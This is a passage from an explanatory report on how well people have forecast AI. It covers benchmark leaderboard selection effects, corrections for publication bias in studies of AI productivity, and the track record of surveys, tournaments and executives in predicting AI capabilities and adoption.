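LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new visitors voted on the released model. It also noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. It objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation did not separate real differences between versions from luck, and argued that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model.

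Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product. Much of their disagreement over numbers comes from differences in how much the scores vary. The margins on the identical copies were about 21 points either way, which implies chance error of about 11 points. Two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is ordinary. With the same chance error, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would score about 21 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points implies chance error of about 5, which is what more votes would produce. The simulated 50 points requires the versions' scores to vary by about 27 points, which is too much to be luck alone after thousands of votes. LMArena is probably right about the size of the statistical error in a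 score with plenty of votes, but early scores can mislead, as Singh and colleagues argue.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena's first public response did not address companies' ability to hide their other scores. Those scores would show how good a company's models usually are, and new votes on the winning version don't reveal them. Choosing the version that wins the most votes also favours whatever voters like, which may not be what a buyer needs. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from the site, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks.

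Sometimes the public can't get the version of a model that earned the score. In April 2025 LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its high-scoring Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the public version as a separate entry.

The site, now called Arena, has since changed its rules, which affects what a forecaster can expect from a launch score today. Arena's policy, updated on 30 April (Arena, 2026), requires a company to confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model until it can retest it. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the score of a model tested before release stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. These rules address the release of a different model from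 the one tested and most of the effect of luck on the score, but companies may still test several versions, withdraw any of them, and keep the results private.

A forecaster who sees a preliminary score can wait for the new votes or, if there isn't time, subtract an allowance for luck. If a company seems to have tested 20 versions and the chance error is 5 points, the allowance is at most about 9 points. A test that the company could not have used to choose the model, such as one that appeared after the release, is also useful. The same applies to a coding tool's launch page, where the vendor may have chosen among prompts, settings and repeated runs as well as models.

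### When a correction makes the estimate worse

A corrected estimate is less biased on average, but it can be further from the truth in a particular case. The toy example's PET estimate of 0.05 had an interval from −0.10 to 0.20, which includes the precision-weighted mean of 0.19 that it replaced. Real AI literatures are often not much bigger than the toy example. Bartoš and Schimmack say that a chart of test results is unlikely to be informative with only 10 to 30 estimates, and the coding meta-analysis has 16. With so few estimates, failing to find bias is only weak evidence that there is none.

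Real differences between small and large studies are harder to handle. Small trials of an AI tutor might give students an hour a day with a trained teacher beside them, while large trials give them only a login. If the effect size is 0.6 in the small trials and 0.1 in the large ones, PET would treat the difference as bias even if every trial was published. Its estimate would be close to zero, which would be badly wrong for a school that plans to provide the teacher. Strohmaier and colleagues found larger effects in mathematics when students spent more time with the AI and when a teacher or tutor led the work. Before applying a correction, a forecaster should therefore check what the small studies did differently and, where possible, compare studies that used similar methods.

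Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues warn in *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* that standardized effects and their standard errors are mechanically correlated, because the formula for the standard error includes the effect. With 20 students in each group, the standard error is about 0.32 if the effect is zero and 0.39 if it is 2. In a regression, this correlation can look like a sign of missing studies, especially in a literature with implausibly large effects, such as the one on ChatGPT and learning.

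Researchers also distort the evidence when they keep collecting data or changing the analysis until a result becomes significant. Correction methods assume that results are missing, not that researchers reworked them. Bartoš and Schimmack note that in extreme cases of such reworking, the corrected average is often too low. *ChatGPT in Education* (2025), a critique of the learning studies, concludes that their pooled effects may overstate or understate the benefits because the treatments and control groups are so loosely defined.

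For AI, the most important limit of these corrections may be that the evidence is old. Wang and Fan's studies appeared between November 2022 and February 2025, Coupé and Wu's review dates from May 2025, and the coding studies end in 2025, so even a perfect correction would estimate the effect of tools that few people still use. Strohmaier and colleagues reduce the delay by updating their review often, but the studies they add still take months to run and write up.

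The literature gives little sign that newer tools help more. Bartoš and colleagues found no substantial difference between learning studies published before and after 2023. Maier and colleagues added the coding studies to their average in order of publication, found that it stayed near 0.33, and suggested that more capable models may not be the main driver of productivity. But a running average changes slowly. If 12 older results averaged 0.33 and four newer ones averaged 0.50, the overall figure would rise only to 0.37, well within the margin of error. METR's developer trials found a slowdown with early-2025 tools but an apparent gain with newer ones, which is a reason to suspect that the pooled figures understate the effect of newer tools.

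It therefore helps to adjust separately for publication bias and outdated tools, and to write down both adjustments. Suppose the firm's forecaster starts with an average gain of 17% and assumes that results vary between firms with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The chance that the assistant raises output by at least 10% is then 76%. Correcting the average to 8% for publication bias lowers the chance to 42%. If the forecaster judges that current tools add 5 points to the older tools' gain, the chance rises to 62%. The 5-point estimate has the least support of the numbers in this calculation, and correcting for publication bias can't provide it, because none of the studies tested the version the firm would buy.

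## How well forecasters predicted AI capabilities

The firm's forecaster had to guess how much newer coding tools add to the gains that researchers measured with older ones. People have been predicting what AI will be able to do since the 1950s, and enough of those predictions can now be checked to give a rough base rate. The earliest forecasters expected far too much progress. Since about 2021 most groups have expected too little, at least on tasks that a computer can score, but the people who expected the most have also forecast poorly in some years.

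Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from an early version of the MIRI collection. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to everyone else's. Surveys are better evidence, because people volunteered these predictions and the sample is therefore subject to selection bias.

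### The surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
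|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, each person surveyed gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

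Few people answered the survey, so those with strong feelings about AI may have been overrepresented. The team paid respondents, revealed little about the subject in the invitation, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would overtake people, so enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the sample, although no check can establish what the people who didn't reply thought.

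The date by which survey respondents expected AI to be able to do every task hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier over the next fourteen months, during which ChatGPT launched. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two gave similar answers to the rest, so the wider sample doesn't explain the shift.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

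The wording of the question has affected forecasts about as much as anything that happened in AI. Grace's team randomly assigned half of respondents to estimate how many years it would take for the chance of an outcome to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of the outcome within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a settled view would give consistent answers in both formats. In 2023, the format alone moved the date for a 50% chance of machines beating humans at every task from 2040, among respondents who supplied years, to 2057, among those who supplied probabilities.

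The wording of the question also changed forecasts about narrow skills. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that in 2016, researchers asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of acquiring a certain image-classification skill said 2020. Those asked for the chance that AI would have the skill by 2026 also said 50%. One possible reason is that a list of distant years makes a long wait look normal, but the surveys don't test this.

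The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is larger still, at about 70 years, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Respondents to the occupations question first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, which may have made full automation seem further away.

A forecaster who consults experts should ask them for both a year and a probability. If the answers are 17 years apart, the experts don't have a firm date in mind, and the forecaster's own range should be at least that wide.

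### Which milestones came early

AI Impacts also asked about smaller milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel, and Scott Alexander graded 32 of them in 2023. For the 2016 survey, Alexander counted six that AI had reached before the date by which the experts gave it a 50% chance, and six on which it was late. The experts had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right.

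The 2022 experts answered the same questions and did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected and none came later. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. Some had already happened by the time of the survey. A poker program beat top professionals in 2019, but the 2022 experts predicted this for 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and reached five more milestones that the experts had predicted were four to ten years away.

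The count of nine early milestones and no late ones still overstates the experts' tendency to predict dates that were too late. The earliest date the 2022 experts gave for any milestone was 2024, so none could have been late when Alexander graded them in 2023. The 2016 score has a milder version of the same problem. All six early milestones had a forecast date of 2026, and the other nine with that date could only count as early or pending because they don't come due until the end of 2026. The size of the misses on the ChatGPT milestones is better evidence than the tally.

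The accuracy of the forecasts also depended on the kind of task. The blog Planned Obsolescence points out that in 2016 the experts expected too much progress in games and robotics and too little in language and programming. They expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but it still couldn't in 2023. They expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2026, and it did so in 2021. The largest error was in mathematics, where the 2016 experts expected AI to prove theorems fit for a top journal in 2066. The 2022 experts brought that forward to 2037, but AI had done it by 2026.

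Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast dates slipped by a median of three years. They would not have moved if respondents had kept to their dates, and would have slipped by six years if respondents had repeated "about six years away". The good score of 2016 may therefore have involved some luck, because "five to ten years" was right for language tasks in 2016 but badly wrong six years later.

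### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasters with good general records did no better on language models. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. The superforecasters predicted that by June 2022 the best model would score 57% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, and 13% on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model actually scored 68% and 50%. The forecasters had thought even 20% on MATH extremely unlikely, and Steinhardt had expected less progress than they did.

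The XPT ran the following year, and four of its AI benchmark questions have known answers. The table gives the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
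| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. All four happened largely because AI models improved faster than either group expected, so together they provide little more evidence than one would. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives 65, would therefore greatly overstate the evidence that the experts understood AI better.

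The experts' optimism also made their forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters' on other questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The experts' forecasts about capturing carbon dioxide from the air were also further off than the superforecasters'. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

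Simple trend extrapolation beat the individual forecasters on those 38 questions, and so did a rule that predicted no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not extrapolation. These results are a good reason to calculate the trend before asking anyone's opinion. They are weaker evidence about AI, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would have done very badly on MATH, for example.

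AI questions may also be harder than most. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a formula based on how often such events had happened before, by 1.25 points on all questions and 0.88 on those about AI. That could mean AI is hard to predict, or only that Metaculus picked harder questions about it.

### A survey that came close

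At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress in a survey by the website AI Digest. The respondents looked like a biased sample. According to Epoch AI, most had found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Almost three-quarters reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

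| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

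The starting scores include those of o3, a model that OpenAI announced in December 2024. The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of the ranges contained it, which is good calibration for forecasts of something that changes this fast.

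The median FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because errors cancelled out. Forecasts made before o3 appeared were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high. On Cybench, some respondents reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. It was sensible to consider selective reporting, but they misjudged its direction.

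OpenAI raised its own models' risk ratings in all three categories that could be scored. The forecasters had put the chance of an increase at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They underestimated how much a model could help someone with only basic training. They did less well on the survey's questions about revenue and public concern about AI.

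This survey looked one year ahead and told people the current scores, while the XPT's forecasters had to look two or three years ahead. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that enthusiasts forecast AI better than superforecasters. Within the survey, enthusiasm made little difference to accuracy. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, and chance could easily explain the gap.

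The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped analyse the survey, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Only these three agreed to show their names, so their average is weak evidence of how the staff as a whole performed. The 2026 survey closed to new forecasts in January but has no final scores yet, because its questions run to the end of the year.

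### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Critics treated it as an extreme case of hype. The scenario included many numerical predictions, which allowed the project to grade it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. The project had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, and most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

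The forecasters graded their own predictions, and some of the grades depended on choices they made. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75% instead of 65%, but almost half of those predictions concern computing power. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the forecasters' model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown on their published graph, which contained an error.

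During 2025 the forecasters moved their expected dates later, but AI progress then sped up. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that over the previous three to five months, AI agents had improved at coding faster than expected. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put AI's acceleration of AI research five months ahead of the original scenario. The forecasters all now expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

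That reversal depends on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic supplied the internal data and made METR redact much of the evidence, so outsiders can't check the figure properly. Still, a forecaster who had learned in early 2026 that these people's predictions ran 50% too fast, and had stretched all their dates to match, would have applied that correction just as it stopped working.

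### How long a task AI can complete

METR's measure of task length, its "time horizon", has become the most popular trend to extrapolate. In spring 2026, LEAP asked what the time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In May, before the survey closed, METR reported a result of just over three hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That was already above the public's year-end forecast and close to the experts'.

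The panel's numbers look like the result of using an old growth rate. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run but 135 days in 2025. Those figures are for 50% success, but METR finds similar trends at 80%. Starting from April's 1.5 hours with 255 days left in the year, the long-run rate gives almost exactly what the panel said:

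1.5 × 2^(255/210) = 3.5 hours

The 2025 rate gives 5.6 hours. If we restart from the May measurement, even the long-run rate gives 6.8 hours by the end of December. The panelists may have reasoned differently, but their medians will almost certainly be too low. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described progress in November that had not slowed.

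Forecasts that follow the trend closely can still be wrong. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra had raised the number to allow for a recent speed-up. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By contrast, early in 2025 Greenblatt thought there were good arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two.

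These figures are less certain than a smooth trend line suggests. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with that set of tasks, and that it skips some models for lack of time. The answer to LEAP's question therefore depends partly on which models METR has time to test. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever the method, while uncertainty about how long humans take could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is safer to forecast the number of doublings than the horizon in hours.

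Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Someone who extrapolated from the years when models made the easier progress would have overestimated what came next.

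The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy, since they are self-contained and a program can mark them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimates from other benchmarks that METR would have measured a task length of 26.7 hours at 80% success on September 1. The company data put the length of tasks that AI reliably completes at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so Naam's estimate for METR is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google one.

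Part of that gap comes from comparing the best model anywhere with the models each company was using. For matched models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone, as Naam's critics object. But these adjustments don't eliminate a gap that large, and METR's newer tests also suggest a gap. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same update found that progress on checkable tasks was still exponential.

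### What company leaders predicted

People tend to remember the predictions by heads of AI companies that failed badly or came true in a striking way. A fair sample therefore needs a selection rule set before anyone looks at the outcomes. One such rule is to take every public prediction that a given executive made in a given year, discard those that don't give a date, and score each of the others when its date arrives.

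In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored several groups' forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. A forecaster would have done well by assuming that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take between six and 18 months.

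Todd has argued since March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so a finding of fast progress supports Todd's argument, although Todd's own forecasts were also too low. The choice of period matters more, because the 18 months run to October 2026 and include the speed-up. A comparison that stopped at the end of 2025 would have made the optimists look worse, as the grading of *AI 2027* did.

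Even a prediction with a deadline can be hard to score. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Todd's allowance of an extra year would extend the deadline to September 2026. Google's figure for 2026 was 75% of its new code, so the prediction fails there even with the extra year. It may have come true at other companies, and Amodei didn't say whose code he meant.

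### Whether experts were too early

AI Impacts argued in 2015 that optimists enter the field and make experts' dates too early, which has turned out to be half right. In the XPT, people who knew the field were more optimistic, giving fast progress two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. But on the capabilities that can be scored so far, these experts were still too pessimistic, and the superforecasters were even more so.

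This doesn't settle the question for human-level AI, because there is no outcome to score those forecasts against. AI Impacts was also most worried about forecasts from people working directly on artificial general intelligence, and its surveys covered conference authors, a much broader group. *AI 2027*, written by the forecasters most like the people who worried AI Impacts, predicted developments too early for 2025 and apparently too late for 2026.

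### How much to correct

A forecaster who has only generalists' probabilities for an automatically scored test should probably raise them. In the XPT, the experts' average odds were three times the superforecasters'. Applying that multiplier to a 10% chance that a model will reach some score within two years changes the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%. The experts' average was also too low, which would support a larger multiplier, but four related outcomes from one tournament are too few to set one precisely, and three is already a large adjustment for generalists who have seen the last few years of AI progress.

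It is better to check what rate of progress a forecast assumes and replace that rate only if it is out of date. The LEAP medians implied a doubling about every seven months when the recent figure was between four and five, so using the newer rate would correct their mistake. The AI Digest forecasters were bullish and had the latest scores, and raising their median would have made it less accurate on SWE-bench Verified and no more accurate on FrontierMath. For a one-year forecast from a group like that, the record supports a wide range but no shift in either direction.

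Experts in 2016 expected too much of robots. Hardly any forecasts about work that needs judgement have been scored, and METR's results suggest that models are much further behind on such work than on coding tests. The upward correction shouldn't carry over to robots, to work that needs judgement, or to the date of human-level AI, where the format of the question can move the answer by 17 years.

Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. A year after the Hypermind contest, Steinhardt made new forecasts for MATH and MMLU, and the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecast ranges, close to the middle. In the XPT, superforecasters were far more sceptical about AI than the experts, but in LEAP they expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect. Anyone who still triples superforecasters' odds on AI because of their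 2022 forecasts may be adjusting for an error that the superforecasters have already fixed.

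## How well forecasters predicted AI adoption and its economic effects

Since about 2021, most forecasters have underestimated how well AI would do on tests that a computer can score. A forecaster who raised their expectations in response would still have underestimated AI companies' revenue, but would have been badly wrong to predict that AI would soon replace radiologists. The record is mixed partly because forecasters use the word "adoption" for several different things.

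### Four meanings of adoption

Trying an AI tool, using it for many hours, paying for it and producing more because of it are different outcomes. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The survey found that 69% of firms use AI. More than two-thirds of the executives regularly use it themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

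The same survey therefore supports both "most firms have adopted AI" and "AI has changed nothing at most firms" as headlines. The number of hours executives spend using AI helps explain how both can be true. If AI doubled an executive's speed for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, the executive would get about 4% more done, a gain few firms could detect.

Figures on AI spending often come from Ramp, which manages other firms' expenses. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026. But SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by Stanford economists, points out that Ramp's customers are not a representative sample and lean towards technology firms.

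Figures on who has tried AI also need careful reading. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) opens with the claim that 57% of Americans have used AI tools, but the survey question behind it, from June 2025, was whether anyone in the household had used AI at least once in the past two months. Only 4.5% of respondents reported using AI instead of hiring a person.

### The official figures, and firms' forecasts of their own use

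The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Bureau's data by the consultant Kent Applied. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the latest six surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine.

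Estimates of AI adoption are lower when they count firms than when they count the people who work in them. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI at the turn of 2026, or 32% when each firm is weighted by its number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work.

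| Measure | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI (Kent Applied) | 24.6% | September–October 2026 |
| US firms with 250 or more employees (Willison) | 40.7% | Six surveys to October 2026 |
| US workers using generative AI for work (Allen) | 41% | November 2025 |
| Ramp's business customers paying for AI (St. Louis Fed) | Over 50% | September 2026 |
| Households that have used AI recently (USAFacts) | 57% | June 2025 |
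| Firms in four countries using AI (Yotzov and colleagues) | 69% | Published February 2026 |

Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, explains that the Bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services", which leaves out a firm that uses it only to answer customers. On that definition, use rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about any business function, and the measured rate jumped to about 18%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). A forecast of 14% for the end of 2025 would have been too high on the old question and too low on the new one.

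Willison also recalls a September 2025 chart from the investment firm Apollo Global Management that appeared to show AI use at large companies falling from about 14% to 12%. On the broader question, AI use at these companies rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October, so anyone who extrapolated the dip was wrong. The data may soon have another break, because on 19 October the Bureau, following an executive order, started asking firms about "Super Intelligence or SI".

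British figures show similar growth. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that the share of businesses with at least ten employees using AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,503 businesses of all kinds by telephone between January and April. It found that 32% used AI, up from 16% a year earlier, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026).

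The American survey also asks firms what they expect to do in the next six months, and some of these adoption forecasts can now be checked. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that around 9% of firms planned to use AI at the beginning of 2025, and that the actual rate by the end of June was in line with that. At the turn of 2026, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months. Use was between 17% and 20% in the months to early May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and 24.6% by early October, so it probably passed 22% around the middle of the year. These firms had nothing to sell, and they were forecasting their own decisions over a short period, which is much easier than forecasting everyone else's.

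The executives in the Yotzov survey saw almost no effect from AI on productivity or employment at their firms over the last three years, but they expect it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Their employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. These forecasts can't be checked until about 2029.

### Radiologists and driverless cars

People still quote the forecasts about radiologists and driverless cars because those forecasts failed. This makes them a poor guide to how often adoption forecasts fail, but they help explain why some do.

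In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten. Ten years have now passed. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts that year. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

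The 2016 remark combined a forecast about capability with a forecast about jobs. The capability forecast was fairly accurate, since software can now match radiologists on some narrow tasks. The jobs forecast depended on reading scans being most of a radiologist's work, but in a 2012 study of three hospitals, which Deena Mousa cites in the magazine *Works in Progress*, radiologists spent only 36% of their time on it. If AI took over all of that work, each radiologist could handle 1/0.64, or 1.56, times as many cases. Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists only if demand grew by less than 56%, and doctors tend to order more scans when scans become quicker and cheaper.

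The table below gives one well-known, dated forecast about driverless cars from each of five American companies prominent in the field, including the one that eventually succeeded. The sample probably over-represents forecasts that turned out wrong.

| Company | Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (now Waymo) | Ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years (2012) | 2017 | Trial rides with a human at the wheel in 2017, driverless rides for the public in 2020 |
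| Lyft | Most of its rides will be in autonomous cars (2016) | 2021 | Hardly any were |
| Ford | A car with no steering wheel for ride-hailing (2016) | 2021 | Ford never launched it and closed its self-driving partner in 2022 |
| General Motors | A large robotaxi service in cities (2017) | 2019 | A small one opened to the public in 2022, and GM stopped funding it in 2024 |
| Tesla | More than a million robotaxis (2019) | 2020 | A few cars began paid rides in 2025, with an employee on board |

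Google expected to launch robotaxis in five years and took eight. GM expected to take two years and took more than four. Tesla expected to take one year and took six, and then launched only a tiny fraction of the fleet it had promised. Ford and Lyft fell far short of what they had announced. But by spring 2025 Waymo was providing about 250,000 paid rides a week, so anyone who had concluded from the failures of 2021 that robotaxis would never work was also wrong. A launch date is a poor guide to how many people will use a service, and LEAP sensibly asks about robotaxis' share of trips instead.

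### Code written by AI, and consultants' forecasts

When Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of code, he also said it might be writing essentially all code within twelve months. This second prediction is a useful case because he ran an AI company and gave a date. In February 2026, a month before the deadline, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Code had written about 4% of changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. That is a lower limit on AI's share because it leaves out rival tools and AI-written code that developers pasted in without saying so. But even Google's 75% is not essentially all, so the prediction failed for programming in general, even if it came true inside Anthropic.

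Consultancies publish so many predictions that a foolish one is easy to find. The three predictions below each give a number and a deadline of 2025 or 2026, and one is pessimistic.

In October 2023 the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2026 more than 80% of enterprises would have used generative AI models or put applications based on them into production. The Census figure for large firms is about half that, even though it includes every kind of AI. The 69% in the Yotzov survey is much closer. The prediction may have come true if "enterprise" means only the very largest corporations, which Gartner's wording allows.

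In July 2024 Gartner also predicted that by the end of 2025 firms would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after a first trial. A 2025 survey by S&P Global found that the average organisation had scrapped 46% of its AI trials before putting them into use. The two firms counted slightly different things, but Gartner's pessimism seems to have been justified.

The third prediction can't be scored. McKinsey wrote in 2013 that the automation of knowledge work could have an economic impact of $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion a year by 2025. The total includes consumer benefits that national accounts don't record, and the word "could" makes the prediction compatible with any outcome.

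Pessimistic numbers need the same scrutiny. *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by MIT's NANDA project, is famous for finding that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI. According to its abstract, which appears in the University of Rochester's *AI Use in the Workplace*, 60% of organisations evaluated a tool built for particular businesses, 20% tried one out and 5% put one into production. On those figures, a quarter of the organisations that ran a trial went on to use the tool. Most of the other 95% never ran a trial, so they aren't evidence that the tools failed.

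### Revenue and public concern

Respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else, but they still underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

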